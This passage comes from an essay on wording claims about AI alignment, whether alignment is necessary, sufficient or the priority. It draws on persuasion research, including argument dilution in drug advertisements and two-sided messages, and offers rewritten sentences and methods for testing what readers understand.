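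Speakers who admit to not knowing one thing may be doubted on things they do know. Readers of the nonsense caveats became less sure of the researchers' confidence in general, without good reason. An alignment researcher who says "I'm no expert on AI policy" may sound less sure about alignment too. Admitting one specific gap, such as not knowing how likely a coup is, should raise less doubt.

### Choosing negative wording

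Judging by the marble experiment, "No future goes well unless we solve alignment" should mislead fewer people than "We lose unless we solve alignment". The first wording is only slightly stiff, but it doesn't help much. Some people would still hear that alignment is enough, and listeners couldn't tell from it whether alignment should come first. A journalist who finds it awkward will also probably change it to "We lose unless".

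### Making three claims instead of one

A speaker who has time for more than one sentence can address necessity, sufficiency and priority separately. They could say, "We lose if nobody solves alignment. Solving it wouldn't be enough. I don't know whether it should get the next grant." The listener then doesn't have to infer the speaker's view on any of the three. If the audience isn't technical, the speaker should also explain which kind of alignment they mean, as Jha and colleagues advise.

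The case for this is mostly common sense. *Normatively Responsible Advocacy* (2006) reports that people are commonly more persuasive when they state their overall position clearly and refute counterarguments. That is encouraging, but a speaker can persuade people without being understood, and a clear position on alignment could still leave listeners unsure what the speaker thinks about other issues.

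Three sentences take longer to say than one, and a journalist can still quote only the first. Speakers also have to decide what they think. Some will find they have no opinion about priority, or that they disagree with colleagues who have been using the same slogan. This is awkward for a campaign that relies on the slogan to keep its members together, but it lets critics respond to what speakers actually claim.

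### The case against completeness

Experiments on drug advertisements suggest that listing everything that could go wrong is no better than naming one extra condition. American rules require these advertisements to mention common side effects as well as serious ones, so a warning about strokes may come with a warning about dry mouth. Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017), in *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct to Consumer Drug Advertisements*, found that the minor side effects make the whole list sound less serious.

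In their first experiment, 804 people listened to a real commercial for an antidepressant. Half heard all 78 seconds, and half heard a version without the three seconds that mentioned three minor side effects. People who heard the full version rated the side effects as less severe overall. They also remembered more of the major side effects than the other group did, so they hadn't been paying less attention. The same happened with printed advertisements for other drugs. Across six studies, mentioning the minor side effects lowered ratings of severity by just over a quarter of a standard deviation.

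Sivanathan and Kakkar suggest this happens because people judge a list by the average seriousness of its items, when they should be adding the dangers up. Suppose a listener rates failed alignment 9 out of 10 and a seizure of power 8, for an average of 8.5. If the speaker also mentions spam, rated 3, and worse customer service, rated 2, the average falls to 5.5, even though extra dangers can't make the future safer.

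This is a reason to leave out lesser harms, but not other necessary conditions. By definition, we lose if any necessary condition fails, so none of them is minor. But listeners decide for themselves what sounds minor, and "institutions that adapt" may sound as minor as dry mouth to someone who hasn't thought about what happens when institutions fail. A speaker who mentions this condition should say what would go wrong without it, or choose one whose importance is easier to see.

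Emphasis can also help. In the last experiment, some people saw the major side effects in large red type and the minor ones in ordinary black type. They judged the full list to be as severe as other people judged the major side effects alone. A report on AI could similarly put two or three necessary conditions in its summary and leave lesser harms for a later chapter.

The studies were about drug side effects, not conditions for a good future, so applying their results here is an extrapolation. In several of them, mentioning minor side effects made the drug seem safer but had no direct effect on how attractive people found it. Dilution might likewise make AI sound less dangerous without changing what people want governments to do.

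### Does admitting a weakness make a speaker less persuasive?

Someone who wants more money for alignment may see "it won't be enough" as an argument for the other side. Researchers call a message two-sided if it mentions opposing arguments and one-sided if it leaves them out. *Balanced Arguments Are More Persuasive* describes Daniel O'Keefe's meta-analysis of 107 studies with 20,111 participants. Outside advertising, two-sided messages were more persuasive and more credible than one-sided ones only if they refuted the opposing arguments, a condition the headline omits. Two-sided messages that only mentioned the opposing arguments were less persuasive than one-sided ones and no more credible. An earlier meta-analysis had found the same split for persuasion.

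A speaker who is asking for money shouldn't stop at "Alignment won't be enough." They could add, "That isn't a reason to neglect it, because preventing coups won't save us from an AI that nobody controls." The speaker then keeps the qualifier and answers the objection it invites.

The choice of wording usually makes little difference to persuasion, however. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers of persuasive messages face. The typical average effect was a correlation of about 0.10. If half of all readers were persuaded overall, that would be roughly the difference between persuading 55% of them with one option and 45% with the other. Even the option that did better on average could easily do worse in the next study. A speaker therefore loses little by being honest and choosing the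 wording that people are least likely to misunderstand.

The choice of topic may matter more than the wording. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages about the risks of AI on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each person completed fifteen rounds, picking the most and least compelling of four messages in each. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst.

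The researchers work for advocacy and policy organisations and wanted to know what would get people to sign petitions or contact politicians. They asked which messages were compelling but didn't observe whether anyone acted. The method also produces only relative scores, so the weakest message could still persuade people. With three messages per theme, one weak message can lower the whole theme's score, as a message about an AI therapist did for mental health. The paper's abstract says that existential risk did worst "across all demographics", but existential risk came fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

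Trippenbach and colleagues didn't compare messages with and without qualifiers, or test claims about what is necessary. Their results give campaigners a reason to talk about jobs, but not to drop the qualifier from a sentence about alignment. Switching the subject to jobs also carries a risk, because people who join a campaign out of fear of unemployment may support measures that protect jobs and do nothing for alignment.

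### Rewriting the sentence

What a speaker should say depends on how much room the setting gives them and on whether they mean that alignment is necessary or that it should come first. The table gives one version for each case.

| Setting | Speaker means only that alignment is necessary | Speaker means that alignment should come first |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | We lose without AI alignment, and could still lose with it | Put AI alignment first, but don't stop there |
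| Ministerial briefing | If nobody solves alignment, we expect AI to end in disaster, whatever else the government does. Solving it would not be enough, because a small group could use obedient AI to seize power. We have not compared the two as uses of public money. | We recommend spending the next £10 million on alignment research, because we think it would do more good there than on preventing a seizure of power. Both are necessary, and neither is enough. |
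| Research paper | We argue that alignment, meaning that AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, is necessary for a good outcome. We do not argue that it is sufficient, or that it should take priority over other necessary conditions. | We argue that alignment, meaning that AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, is necessary for a good outcome but not sufficient. We also argue that it is the priority, given our estimates of each condition's probability and the cost of raising it. |

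The first headline guards only against the reading that alignment is enough. It has no room for a second condition, which would have to go in a subheading. The briefing does have room, and it needs to state that nobody has compared the two uses of public money. Otherwise, a minister with a budget will assume that the officials have compared them.

In the first version for a research paper, "We do not argue that it is sufficient" leaves open whether the researchers think alignment is sufficient, which suits a paper that hasn't examined the question. Researchers who believe that alignment would not be enough should say so directly, as in the second version.

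The versions in the right-hand column state the ranking openly. Someone who thinks alignment should come first, but says only that it is necessary, can fall back on the weaker claim when challenged. Saying "first" removes that option, but it also invites the right questions about probabilities and costs.

### Asking readers what they understood

Any of these versions could still mislead people, and the simplest way to find out is to ask a few readers before publishing. To test for the sufficiency reading, the writer can ask, "Suppose somebody solves alignment tomorrow. According to the text, what happens next?" This is better than asking "Could we still lose?", which hints at the answer. To test for the priority reading, the writer can ask where the text's author would spend the next million dollars, and include "The author doesn't say" as a possible answer. Both questions should be about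 the author's view, since readers may have strong opinions of their own.

Asking readers "Is this clear?" won't reveal the misreading. Bott and colleagues point out that people can misjudge how well they have understood a text. Someone who has confidently concluded that alignment is enough will say that the text is clear. The writer's colleagues are also poor test readers, because they already know the qualifier and may supply it themselves.

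A test with ten readers will usually catch a common misreading. If one reader in five misunderstands a sentence, there is an 89% chance that at least one of the ten will. If only one in twenty does, the chance falls to 40%. Comparing two versions of a sentence takes more readers. A writer would need about 80 for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the misreading rate from 40% to 20%. That is too many for a speech, but reasonable for a campaign that plans to use the same slogan for years.

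A campaign could also ask the same people the questions again a week later. Bott and colleagues asked their questions straight after each story, so they couldn't tell whether readers still remembered the caveats later. People tend to remember the gist of what they read and forget the details, and "we lose unless we solve alignment" is easier to remember than the caveat that follows it.
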